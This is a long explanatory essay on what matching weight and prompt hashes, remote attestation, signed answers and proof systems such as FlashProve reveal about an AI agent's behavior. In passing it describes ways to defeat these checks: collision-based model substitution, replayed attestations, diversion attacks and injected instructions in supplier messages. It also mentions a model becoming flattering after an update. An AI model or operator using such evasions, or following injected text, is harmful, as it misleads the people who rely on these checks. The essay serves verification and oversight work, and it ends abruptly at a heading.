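# What a matching weights-and-prompt hash does and does not tell about an AI agent's behavior

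## Weights, prompts, hashes and attestation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order, and then carries them out. Agents now deal with services and agents run by other organizations, and either side may want to know what the other is running. One way to find out is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's exact bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. Suppose a reviewer has approved a particular model with a particular set of instructions. If the hashes of the files behind a running agent match those of the approved files, the agent is running the approved files. The match doesn't establish how the agent will act, because that also depends on much besides the model and its instructions.

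Suppose an operator runs a purchasing agent for small laboratories. A laboratory sends a request in plain English (forty boxes of gloves, by Friday), and the agent looks up suppliers, compares quotes and spends the laboratory's money. Its instructions are to buy only from approved suppliers and to get a person's consent for any order above $5,000. An outside reviewer has examined the model and the instructions, and the operator publishes the hash of each. Before a laboratory hands over its payment details, its own software checks both hashes.

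### The parts of an agent

The weights are the learned numbers that define a trained model, and a large model has billions of them. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software that serves the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The system prompt is a text file of standing instructions from the operator, who can rewrite it in a minute. The model receives it ahead of any user input.

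In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identity of a model from that of an agent, by which they mean a model set up for a particular job. A hash of the weights identifies the model, and a hash of the system prompt helps to identify the agent. They consider two deployments of the same weights to be the same model even if the deployments behave differently.

The scaffold is an ordinary program that surrounds the model and does what the model cannot do for itself. It works in a loop. On each turn, it builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the system prompt, the request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever it has retrieved from memory. It then calls the model. If the model's output is a tool call, such as a search of a supplier's catalog for gloves, the scaffold runs the search, stores the result, builds a new context that includes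 it, and calls the model again. An order for gloves might take a dozen turns. By the ninth, most of the context comes from suppliers' websites and the agent's own earlier turns, and the operator's instructions are a small part of it.

### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256, the function most often used for this purpose, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that an approved hash function should have. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash. The operator can therefore publish the hash of its system prompt without revealing the prompt, although anyone who guesses the text exactly can confirm the guess. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash as a given file. Collision resistance means that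 nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a hash, even when free to choose both.

Finding a second file that matches a given file's hash (a second preimage) is much harder than finding any two files whose hashes match (a collision). *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) defines a strength of N bits as 2^N operations of work for the attacker. NIST puts the second-preimage strength of SHA-256 at 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) = log₂(len(M)/512) and len(M) is the given file's length in bits, so longer files are slightly easier targets. For 131 gigabytes of weights, L(M) is about 31, which leaves about 225 bits. The collision strength is only 128 bits, whatever the length, because an attacker who can choose both files can compare every candidate with every other. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability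 2^−256, so a match becomes likely once n approaches 2^128.

Which figure applies depends on who makes the files. A thief who breaks into the operator's server and wants to replace the approved weights with doctored ones must match an existing hash, which takes about 2^225 operations. A dishonest provider can prepare a harmless model and a harmful one together, adjust both until their hashes match, submit the harmless one for review and run the other. This attack takes about 2^128 operations, because the laboratory is relying on collision resistance when the provider makes both files. Dang describes the same trick with signed documents, in which a "malicious message preparer" finds two messages with the same hash, gets a signer to sign one, and then presents the other as the signed one.

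That is still far out of reach, since computing 2^128 hashes at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Weaker hashes are the practical danger. SHA-1, an older function, has a collision strength below 80 bits, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Shortening a hash also weakens it. By Dang's rule, a hash cut to λ bits has a collision strength of λ/2. If the laboratory's staff compare only the first 16 hexadecimal characters on a screen, they are checking 64 bits, and a dishonest provider needs about 2^32 attempts to find a collision, which would take an afternoon at most.

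A large model usually comes as several files, so "the hash of the weights" tends to mean a hash of a list of hashes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes one such scheme. For each model in its catalog, NVIDIA publishes a manifest with a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. One digital signature covers the whole bundle. A customer who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and confirm where the model came from and that nobody has altered it since.

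### One attestation, in order

The agent runs on the operator's machines and the laboratory has downloaded nothing, so an operator could publish the hash of the approved model while running a cheaper one. Remote attestation is meant to detect this kind of substitution. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Here the operator's server is the attester, and the laboratory's software is both the verifier and the relying party.

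The operator first loads the serving software, the weights and the system prompt into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the computer that the operating system cannot read or alter.

The system measures the parts as they load by computing their hashes. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a measurement that chains together the hashes of the serving program, the weights, the scoring rubric with its prompt template, and the security settings. Other systems measure less. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built one in which the TEE measures a public safety filter and the program around it, but not the developer's private agent, which loads afterwards. An attestation covers only what the system measured, so the laboratory needs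 to know that the measurement included the weights and the prompt.

Next the hardware signs. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the signing key never leaves the hardware and the nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier has just sent. Without the nonce, an operator could record a genuine attestation on Monday, swap the model on Tuesday and replay the recording for the rest of the year. For the purchasing agent, the hashes of the weights and the prompt must be in the signed part too.

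In Bicakci's account, the laboratory's software then checks that the signature traces back to the chip manufacturer, that the measurement equals the reference value, and that the nonce is the one it sent. Jin and colleagues altered a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every change and took about five milliseconds per check. The reference value is more likely to be the weak point. Bicakci points out a conflict of interest when the body under scrutiny also maintains the list of approved hashes, and prefers an independent custodian. By the same reasoning, the laboratory should get its two reference values from the reviewer, not from the operator's website.

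Finally, the laboratory accepts or refuses. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, apply the idea to agents. Their software compares the model, selected tools and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values, and rejects any mismatch before the model runs. It checks only once, when a request first enters the federation of organizations, and not again for agents that the request reaches later.

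Two recent findings, neither about the hash, affect how far the procedure can be trusted. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The laboratory could therefore receive a valid attestation from one machine and send its payment details to another. The second finding could affect the attestation's signature. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. They say there is no immediate threat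 to the public, and their announcements do not describe the weaknesses. Mozilla understands that at least one widely used public-key system is affected. Attestation signatures use public-key cryptography, and anyone who could forge them could sign whatever measurement the laboratory expected, even if SHA-256 remained sound.

### What determines the next action

Assume that all of this has gone well and both hashes match. The agent's next action *a* is a draw from a probability distribution π:

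*a* ~ π( · | W, P, C, D, M, T, x, R)

The letters after the bar are the things on which the distribution depends.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the purchasing agent | Fixed by a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Weights | The model that the reviewer examined | Yes |
| P | System prompt | Approved suppliers only, consent above $5,000 | Yes |
| C | Scaffold code | The program that builds the context and submits orders | No |
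| D | Sampling settings | Temperature and top-p, which govern how the next token is picked | No |
| M | Memory | Stored notes on suppliers and past orders | No |
| T | Tools | Catalog search, payment | No |
| x | Input | The laboratory's request and any documents with it | No |
| R | Serving software | The program that runs the model on the operator's chips | No |

Write W\* and P\* for the approved files and h for the hash function. A match means that h(W) = h(W\*) and h(P) = h(P\*). Since nobody can feasibly produce a collision, it follows that W = W\* and P = P\*, and the formula becomes

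*a* ~ π( · | W\*, P\*, C, D, M, T, x, R)

with six letters still free. So a match narrows the possibilities to a family of distributions, one for each way of filling in the other six, and does not single out any member of it.

The family is as wide as it could be when the scaffold is left free. A scaffold could call the approved model with the approved prompt, discard the answer, and order everything from a firm owned by the operator's cousin. Both hashes would match, but neither the weights nor the prompt would influence what the agent buys. A match alone would show that the agent will probably act acceptably only if the probability of an acceptable action were high for every combination of the six that could occur, and with this scaffold it is zero.

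An honest operator would never write such a thing, but the other variables vary under honest operators too. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, and that an agent can read hostile text in the middle of a task and begin to follow it while its model hash still matches and every cryptographic check passes. The loop increases this variation because the result of each action goes into M and affects the next draw, so a single odd quote on the second turn can change the whole order.

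A system can measure more than two files. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a design whose attestation also covers the agent's code, adapters (small add-on weight files) and the user's inputs. In *KNOX* (2026), the verifier checks a weights hash for each model an agent uses, including those for planning, execution and judging compliance with regulations. Each addition changes a "no" in the table to a full or partial "yes". The gain is smaller for inputs than for code, because a reviewer can approve a program in advance, whereas the hash of a supplier's message shows only which message the agent received, and that message may still be malicious.

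A match therefore does not prove good behavior, and would not even if all eight letters were fixed, because a fully specified agent can still behave badly. Bicakci notes that in grant evaluation, a poorly trained model applied consistently produces poor evaluations with flawless attestations. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their own proof as one of safety. One of the filters they tested caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and an attestation that the filter ran is equally valid for the examples it missed.

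Hashes can differ even when the model is the same, because a hash depends on the bytes of a file, while π depends on the numbers those bytes encode, and different bytes can encode the same numbers. An operator who splits the weights into a different set of files (shards) changes the file hashes without changing any weights. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) does change them, but perhaps with little effect on what the agent buys. A hash also doesn't show how large a change is. Adding a stray space to the end of the purchasing agent's prompt changes the hash as much as replacing all the instructions would.

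## The view that a matching hash is the basis of assurance

Someone who puts great weight on a matching hash can accept all of this. Careful holders of the view claim that without a hash, nobody can tell which agent a statement about safety refers to. They do not claim that the hash shows the agent to be safe. Suppose the reviewer reports that the purchasing agent asked for consent on every one of 200 test orders above $5,000. Before the laboratory can rely on that result, it needs to know whether the agent it is about to pay is the one that took the test. If it isn't, the result may be sound but useless to the laboratory.

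Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue for this view in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They start from ordinary software, where a notice about a security flaw lists the affected versions and a firmware audit cites the hash of the binary. These identifiers let a later reader work out whether the finding applies to a particular copy, though they don't make the software secure. A hosted AI model usually has only a name, such as gpt-4o, and the provider can change the weights, prompts, filters and serving software behind that name without announcing it.

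### Bound and unbound claims

Their argument rests on three definitions. A resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

from identifiers to system configurations, where ⊥ stands for an identifier that leads nowhere. A configuration takes in anything that may materially affect the behavior under test, including weights, system prompts, tools, safety filters, inference settings, serving code and hardware. Since the same name can lead to different configurations at different times, or for different users and regions, they write r(i; c) for the configuration that identifier i reaches in context c.

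The resolution is stable for i over a set of contexts C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. This is referential stability. A safety claim about the system called i is then bound, for use in C, if

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

and unbound otherwise. (The second condition is needed because an identifier that always leads nowhere would count as stable.) An unbound claim can still be true of the configuration that someone tested, but nobody can get back to that configuration from the name.

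How stable an identifier is depends on the context. A model name may refer to the same model for an afternoon but not for a year. In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, a branch name moves to newer versions by design, while the hash of a saved version always identifies the same content because Git computes it from that content.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe three kinds of work that go wrong without stable references. The first is replication. If two research groups report different rates at which a hosted model refuses harmful requests, nobody can tell whether the first group was wrong, the methods differed or the model changed in between. The second is auditing. If a provider updates a model after an auditor certifies it for release, the regulator must either pay for new audits on a fixed schedule or accept that any given user may be talking to an uncertified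 system. The third is using an openly released model through a third-party host. The host may compress the model or remove its guardrails but keep the original name, and a customer who relies on tests of the original can't tell that it has changed.

The argument is sound, but it requires more than two matching hashes, because weights and system prompt are only part of a configuration. By this standard, even when both of the laboratory's checks succeed, the reviewer's finding about consent is not tied to the live agent unless the agent would ask for consent whatever its tools, filters and settings. Some assurance also doesn't depend on a comparison with an earlier system, since someone who can test the live agent today can learn about it without knowing its history. The view that an agent should be judged by its behavior starts from this point. The case for hashes is strongest when testing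 is slow or expensive and many people want to reuse one result.

### A provider's own identifier

OpenAI already returns something like the missing identifier. Responses from its older Completions API include a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. It advises developers to treat a change in the field as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six model names in rounds of 100 requests, keeping the temperature at 0 and using the same seed, account and network address throughout. They collected 11,600 observations per name, or 69,600 in all. Because only the date changed on the client's side, they attribute any variation to OpenAI's side.

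| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated model names are supposed to refer to frozen snapshots, and researchers cite them that way. Yet even the most stable one returned 37 different fingerprints in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot be the basis for a safety claim, whether the name is dated or not.

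However, a changed fingerprint may not mean changed behavior. OpenAI does not publish what goes into the field, and a new value could reflect a software patch or a different group of servers running the same weights. The study compares only fingerprints, so it does not show whether the model's answers changed. Its overlap figures suggest that the weights may have stayed the same, since no fingerprint appeared under two different dated snapshots. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says it points to. So the field may well distinguish one snapshot from another while also changing for many reasons unrelated to the weights. An evaluator cannot tell from the field whether a change is harmless or serious. A separate hash of the weights would help, because a software patch would not change it. OpenAI's recent documentation marks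 the field as deprecated, and the company's newer Responses API omits it.

### When the tested and the served model differed

Three disputes from the spring of 2025 show how much a published hash could have settled.

In April 2025, users of ChatGPT noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that put too much emphasis on users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not know whether their findings still held. A hash would have exposed the change, because new training produces new weights. If the rollback restored the old files exactly, the old hash would have returned too, and the researchers could have relied on their findings again. But the changed hash would not have shown that the model had become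 more flattering, since every other update to GPT-4o would also have changed it. People still had to talk to the model to find out that this update was bad.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, reported that the released o3 was a different model. Comparing hashes of the two sets of weights would have shown this when o3 was released, but only if OpenAI had published a hash for the December model, which it never released. The comparison would not have explained the gap in the scores. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing time per problem or a different selection of problems,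 and a hash of the weights does not record any of these.

Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned, but the weights Meta released were different. LMArena later ranked the released version around 32nd. Anyone could hash the released files, so publishing the hash of the version people had voted on would have let every reader see the mismatch. LMArena would still have needed some assurance that the published hash was the right one. If Meta ran the experimental model on its own machines, a hash on Meta's website would have been an unverified claim by Meta, and only an attestation would have tied the hash to the model that was answering.

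In all three cases, a hash would have revealed the change of model much sooner, but only to people who checked it, and it would not have shown how the change affected behavior.

### Refusing to run on a mismatch

Software can do the looking. Agent Trust Infrastructure, the system by Nguyen and Husain, refuses to run an agent on a mismatch.

Before an agent makes any request, the organization that runs it records the approved model, tool list and prompt hash in the agent's identity token. It does this through its own certificate authority, a service that issues signed digital identities. In the full design, each later request carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. Nguyen and Husain say they found no other open-source tool that lets the receiving organization make this comparison.

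They tested the idea in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five different models. In one attack, someone swaps the agent's model for another while its key and certificate stay the same. This swap always succeeded without the check and never succeeded with it. When the attacker rewrote the system prompt, the unprotected agent resisted only 27% of the time, in the cases where the model itself refused its new instructions. The check raised that to 100%. All of the system's checks together add only about 174 microseconds per request.

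One of their side findings supports the case for identification in general. Some models refused an attack that others carried out, so a security result from one model can mislead anyone running another. If the laboratory's reviewer tested the purchasing agent on a model that resists a certain trick, an unannounced switch to a cheaper model could invalidate the result even if the prompt and tools stayed the same.

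However, the check is weaker than one that compares hashes for every component. Nguyen and Husain describe a hash only for the system prompt. They match tools by module and function name, so a function whose body was edited but whose name stayed the same would apparently pass. In the simulation, the comparisons happen inside a single process, with no signed report and no measurement of the host machine.

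A deeper problem is that the calling agent's own organization writes the approved values here, so the receiver learns that the agent is running what its owner approved. This helps against a thief or a rogue employee, but not against an owner who approves a bad agent, the conflict of interest Bicakci warned of in grant evaluation.

### From loaded weights to a particular answer

All of these checks concern what a machine has loaded. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A hash taken at startup would not have settled this by itself, because someone would also have had to show which weights produced which image.

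The laboratory's attestation has the same gap. It shows that the approved weights were in memory when the operator's server answered the challenge, but it doesn't show that those weights produced the supplier recommendation that arrived over the network a minute later. The operator may have sent the request to a smaller model and kept the approved one loaded for inspections.

Signing the answers closes the gap with less overhead. In the scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis outline, the model runs inside a TEE that holds a signing key and signs each answer with it. The attestation ties the key to the measured weights and software. The laboratory checks the attestation once, then checks the signature on each answer. An answer from another model would carry no valid signature. Like the attestation, the signature should cover a fresh nonce, and it should also cover the request, so that the operator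 cannot reuse an old answer.

The signature shows that the measured program released the answer. It shows that the weights produced the answer only if the program runs those weights and signs only their output, so someone has to review the program, and the measurement has to include it. The scheme also depends on the provider setting up the TEE honestly and not controlling the attestation system from end to end, as Ristea and Mavroudis say. The signature doesn't cover the agent's action, because the scaffold can ignore the model's answer. To prevent that, the payment service would have to require the signed answer and compare it with the order.

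In May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the key-management infrastructure for attested inference at commercial scale did not yet exist. The hardware side has since advanced. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, lists several small companies that already sell inference inside TEEs, and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model hosts, the TEE-based hosts still carry at most 0.5% of the traffic. These services mainly sell privacy, but the same certificates also show a client which code is running.

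### FlashProve

The other way to tie an answer to its weights is for the provider to supply a mathematical proof that the answer is what those weights compute, which needs no special hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, quotes an earlier commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype that would make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights." Anthropic released one, called FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

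FlashProve is a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly that reveals nothing about its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, identifies one exact set of weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model answers, the provider's software repeats the computation on the text in a form suited to proof and produces a file of about 19 megabytes. The client can check the file in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, without a graphics chip or access to the weights.

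The commitment and the SHA-256 hash that the reviewer gave the laboratory are different values and cannot be compared directly. Because the commitment hides the weights, someone with access to the weights must confirm that both values belong to the same model.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for any one token. A single Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), citing the project's performance guide, reports that this speed requires batches of 24 requests and that a request proved alone runs at 17 tokens per second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had proved anything about this model, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, which is more than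 5,000 times slower than FlashProve's batched speed.

Producing a proof still takes far more chip time than producing the answer. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times the chip time of ordinary inference, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times from Anthropic's technical report and adds that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing new text one token at a time usually takes more chip time per token, so the overhead is probably lower relative to the total chip time for a long answer. With this much overhead, the laboratory might ask for proofs of a few large orders chosen at random, but not of every turn.

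Three technical limits matter more for an agent than the price. The first is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, and the purchasing agent's instructions and one supplier's web page would fill that.

Another limit is that FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, built from a 4-bit copy of the weights. A proof needs a function with one right answer, but ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps and on what else the chip is processing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that the replacement's top choice for the next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of test passages and 9.4% in another. If the agent's text were like those passages, the two versions would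 diverge after 10 to 15 tokens on average, though a tool call in a fixed format is much more predictable than an encyclopedia article.

The proof therefore applies to the whole-number version. A provider who uses it must either serve that version to customers or accept that some honestly computed answers will have no valid proof. Song regards this as the fundamental objection to FlashProve and similar systems, because providers don't run the model that the proof describes. He also points out that each proof failure of this kind leaks a little information about the hidden computation.

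Decoding, the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities, is the remaining limit. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof checks that one token was the model's top choice. A 200-token reply would need 200 proofs, which would total nearly four gigabytes and take about half an hour on one H100 if each covered a full window of text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply at once, but against a looser standard than the top choice. Neither mode checks random sampling, which many deployed agents use, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes the check.

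Sable removes some of these limits and gives up other things in return.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion each |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked per proof | One by default | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| Random sampling checked | No | Yes |
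| Weights stay hidden | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to inference | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Top token same as 16-bit model's | 91% to 93% of positions | 86% of positions |

The two overhead figures have different baselines, since Solberg compares proving with his own whole-number inference engine and Anthropic compares it with standard serving software. Sable suits a model whose weights are already public. A company that keeps its weights secret could not use it for long, because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

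Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the provider's ordinary inference alone, records its intermediate results, and proves that a random selection of them is correct to within rounding error. The provider commits to the number formats, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so this scheme comes closest of the three to covering the agent's whole model side. But random checks catch only large-scale cheating. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is tolerable if the worry is that the provider will switch to a cheaper model to save money, but it does not help a laboratory worried about the supplier's name, which is only a few tokens long. The scheme is also far too slow to be practical, since one proof takes 450 seconds of chip time on a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

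FlashProve has two advantages over signed answers that do not depend on its speed. It builds its proofs from hash functions and does not require trusting a chip maker's signing keys, so the kind of break in public-key signatures that cryptographers now worry about would not let anyone forge the proofs. Its designers also proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. To narrow that gap, the team wrote a second, slower checking program in Lean itself, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Anthropic calls the project "intermediate progress," which seems right for agents, since the laboratory could not use it this year.

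### Where identity turns into trust

Most of these sources make claims only about identity, but their wording occasionally goes further. Nguyen and Husain open by saying that existing security tools cannot establish whether an agent is "operating as intended," and present their system as the answer. The system's attestation establishes that the agent has its approved model, tools and prompt. An agent with all three can still follow a malicious instruction in a supplier's message, and they state that the attestation does not defend against this. In their results, the attestation check stopped every swapped model and every rewritten prompt, while the complete system, which adds permission checks on each tool call, contained 84% of attacks overall.

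Anthropic opens its announcement by observing that when you meet a friend in person, "you have many ways to know it is really them," while with an AI model you have almost none. This is a fair point about identity. But recognizing a friend is reassuring because friends tend to behave much the same from day to day, whoever has spoken to them in between. The same weights can behave quite differently under a new system prompt, and FlashProve would verify the answers just as readily.

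Ristea and Mavroudis come closest to stating the inference. They write that a regulator should be able to ask whether the deployed system is the one that was certified: "If yes, the certification stands." This is reasonable under their definition of "system", which also covers the tools, filters, settings and serving code. But the definition does not support that conclusion for a reader who has only the weights and prompt hashes and treats them as the whole system. If the purchasing agent's operator connected a new payment tool, both hashes would still match the certificate.

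## The view that tested properties should be attested, not only files

A laboratory cares much more about whether a purchasing agent will ask before spending $8,000 than about which files the agent runs. Some researchers therefore want the signed statement to include a test result as well as a file hash. The idea goes back to a 2004 complaint about personal computers, some of which had begun to ship with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that could sign hashes of the machine's software for a remote party.

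### The objection of 2004

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued that cryptography is "good at certifying entities" but "not suitable for certifying behavior." A server asks a client to identify its software in order to establish whether that software will follow some policy, but a signed hash shows only which program is running. The server's operator has to trust that the program will follow the policy, usually because the vendor vouches for it.

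Updates make the problem worse. If users can apply *n* patches independently, a program has 2^*n* possible versions, each with its own hash, so twenty patches allow more than a million. A server cannot keep its list of approved hashes up to date, and a client may put off a security patch to stay on the list. The purchasing agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its operator corrects the spelling of a supplier's name in the system prompt, the hash changes and the laboratory's software rejects the agent, even though the rule about consent hasn't changed.

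In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* raised three objections on behalf of people whose machines had to attest. A company that sells films online cannot analyze every operating system at every patch level, so it will approve a few common ones and shut out Linux users. An attestation also gives the other side an exact list of the machine's software, which is useful to an attacker. And a user who has used the TPM to lock data to one configuration may lose access to that data after an update.

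### An authority that vouches for hashes

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that the verifier ask for a property and leave the configuration to someone else. A trusted third party examines a configuration *S*, recorded as a chain of hashes, and issues a certificate that it has the property φ:

cert = Sign_authority(*S*, φ)

The property φ might be that the operating system keeps programs strictly separate from one another. In one version of the scheme, the verifier names φ and an authority it trusts, and sends a nonce. The chip checks that the authority has signed a certificate for φ and the configuration the chip has measured, then signs φ and the nonce. The verifier learns only that the machine has the property. When a vendor releases a patch, the authority certifies the new configuration for the same φ, and the verifier doesn't need to change anything.

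For the purchasing agent, the reviewer could act as the authority and sign the two approved hashes together with the words "asks for consent above $5,000." After the operator corrects the spelling mistake, the reviewer issues another certificate for the new prompt hash, and the laboratory's software keeps checking for the same property.

Attesting properties makes the laboratory depend on a new party, the authority, to evaluate each configuration competently, refuse false certificates and withdraw a certificate when someone finds a flaw. Sadeghi and Stüble say that both sides must trust the authority fully, and they want some way to detect its misbehavior. For withdrawing ordinary certificates, they offer only short expiry dates, which they consider simple but unsatisfying. Another version of their scheme uses group signatures, where each approved configuration gets its own signing key and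 the verifier cannot tell which key made a signature. With some kinds of group signature, the authority can exclude a configuration that proves insecure. The authority's hardest task is to establish that a configuration has a property. Sadeghi and Stüble leave open how anyone would do this, and they thought it difficult or impossible at the time for a machine to do it by itself.

Haldar and colleagues relied less on an authority's judgment than Sadeghi and Stüble did. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, observed that both groups try to keep the detailed configuration from the verifier, but in different ways. Sadeghi and Stüble translate properties into approved configurations, while Haldar and colleagues run the program inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that can inspect the program and monitor what it does.

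They built one from a Java virtual machine and tested it on a simple file-sharing network, where a dishonest client could direct a flood of traffic at a victim by giving out false addresses or claiming to have files it lacked. A remote server sent the virtual machine a small program that compared each announced address with the client's own and confirmed that each advertised file existed. Five thousand messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. Both proposals still rely on hashes. In this one, the server used an ordinary signed hash to verify that the virtual machine was genuine.

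The closest equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a payment program that blocks any order above $5,000 without recorded consent. The laboratory would then need to verify only that small program, and the rule would hold whichever model the agent used. This works for rules that a program can check, but no program can reliably check whether an agent has chosen a sensible supplier or ignored a manipulative message. For properties like these, the machine-learning versions of the idea rely on tests.

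### A signed test score

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that gives a model's test scores and intended uses. Readers have to take the scores on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, proposed that a TEE run the test and sign the result. A short program, which they call a measurer, loads the model *W* and the test set *B*, hashes both, puts every test question to the model and computes the score:

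*s* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*W*(*x*) = *y*]

Here *N* is the number of test examples, and the bracket counts 1 when the model's answer to question *x* equals the correct label *y*. The TEE then produces

Sign("accuracy", h(*W*), h(*B*), *s*)

Because one signature covers all three values, nobody can move a good score from one model to another or pass off an easy test as a hard one. The hardware's signature also covers a hash of the measurer, and the verifier accepts an accuracy statement only from a measurer endorsed to make one. Duddu and colleagues wrote similar statements for fairness, for accuracy on deliberately misleading inputs, and for training on a given dataset.

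The authority in the 2004 scheme has less to do here. Someone still has to endorse the measurer and someone has to vouch for the test set, but after that any number of models can be tested without further judgment from either. This deals with the complaint about updates better than the 2004 certificates did. The laboratory could require, for example, at least 99% on this test instead of listing approved hashes, and an operator who changes the prompt could rerun the test and present a new statement the same day. But the statement contains the model's hash, so a verifier can still favor some models over others, which Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to prevent.

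The prototype ran on Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program on an ordinary processor, and tested six small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time an accuracy test took. Signing added proportionally far more time to a single prediction, because a hardware attestation took about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model took less than one to run. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a key once and using it to sign each prediction, as in Ristea and Mavroudis's scheme.

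### Statements about language models

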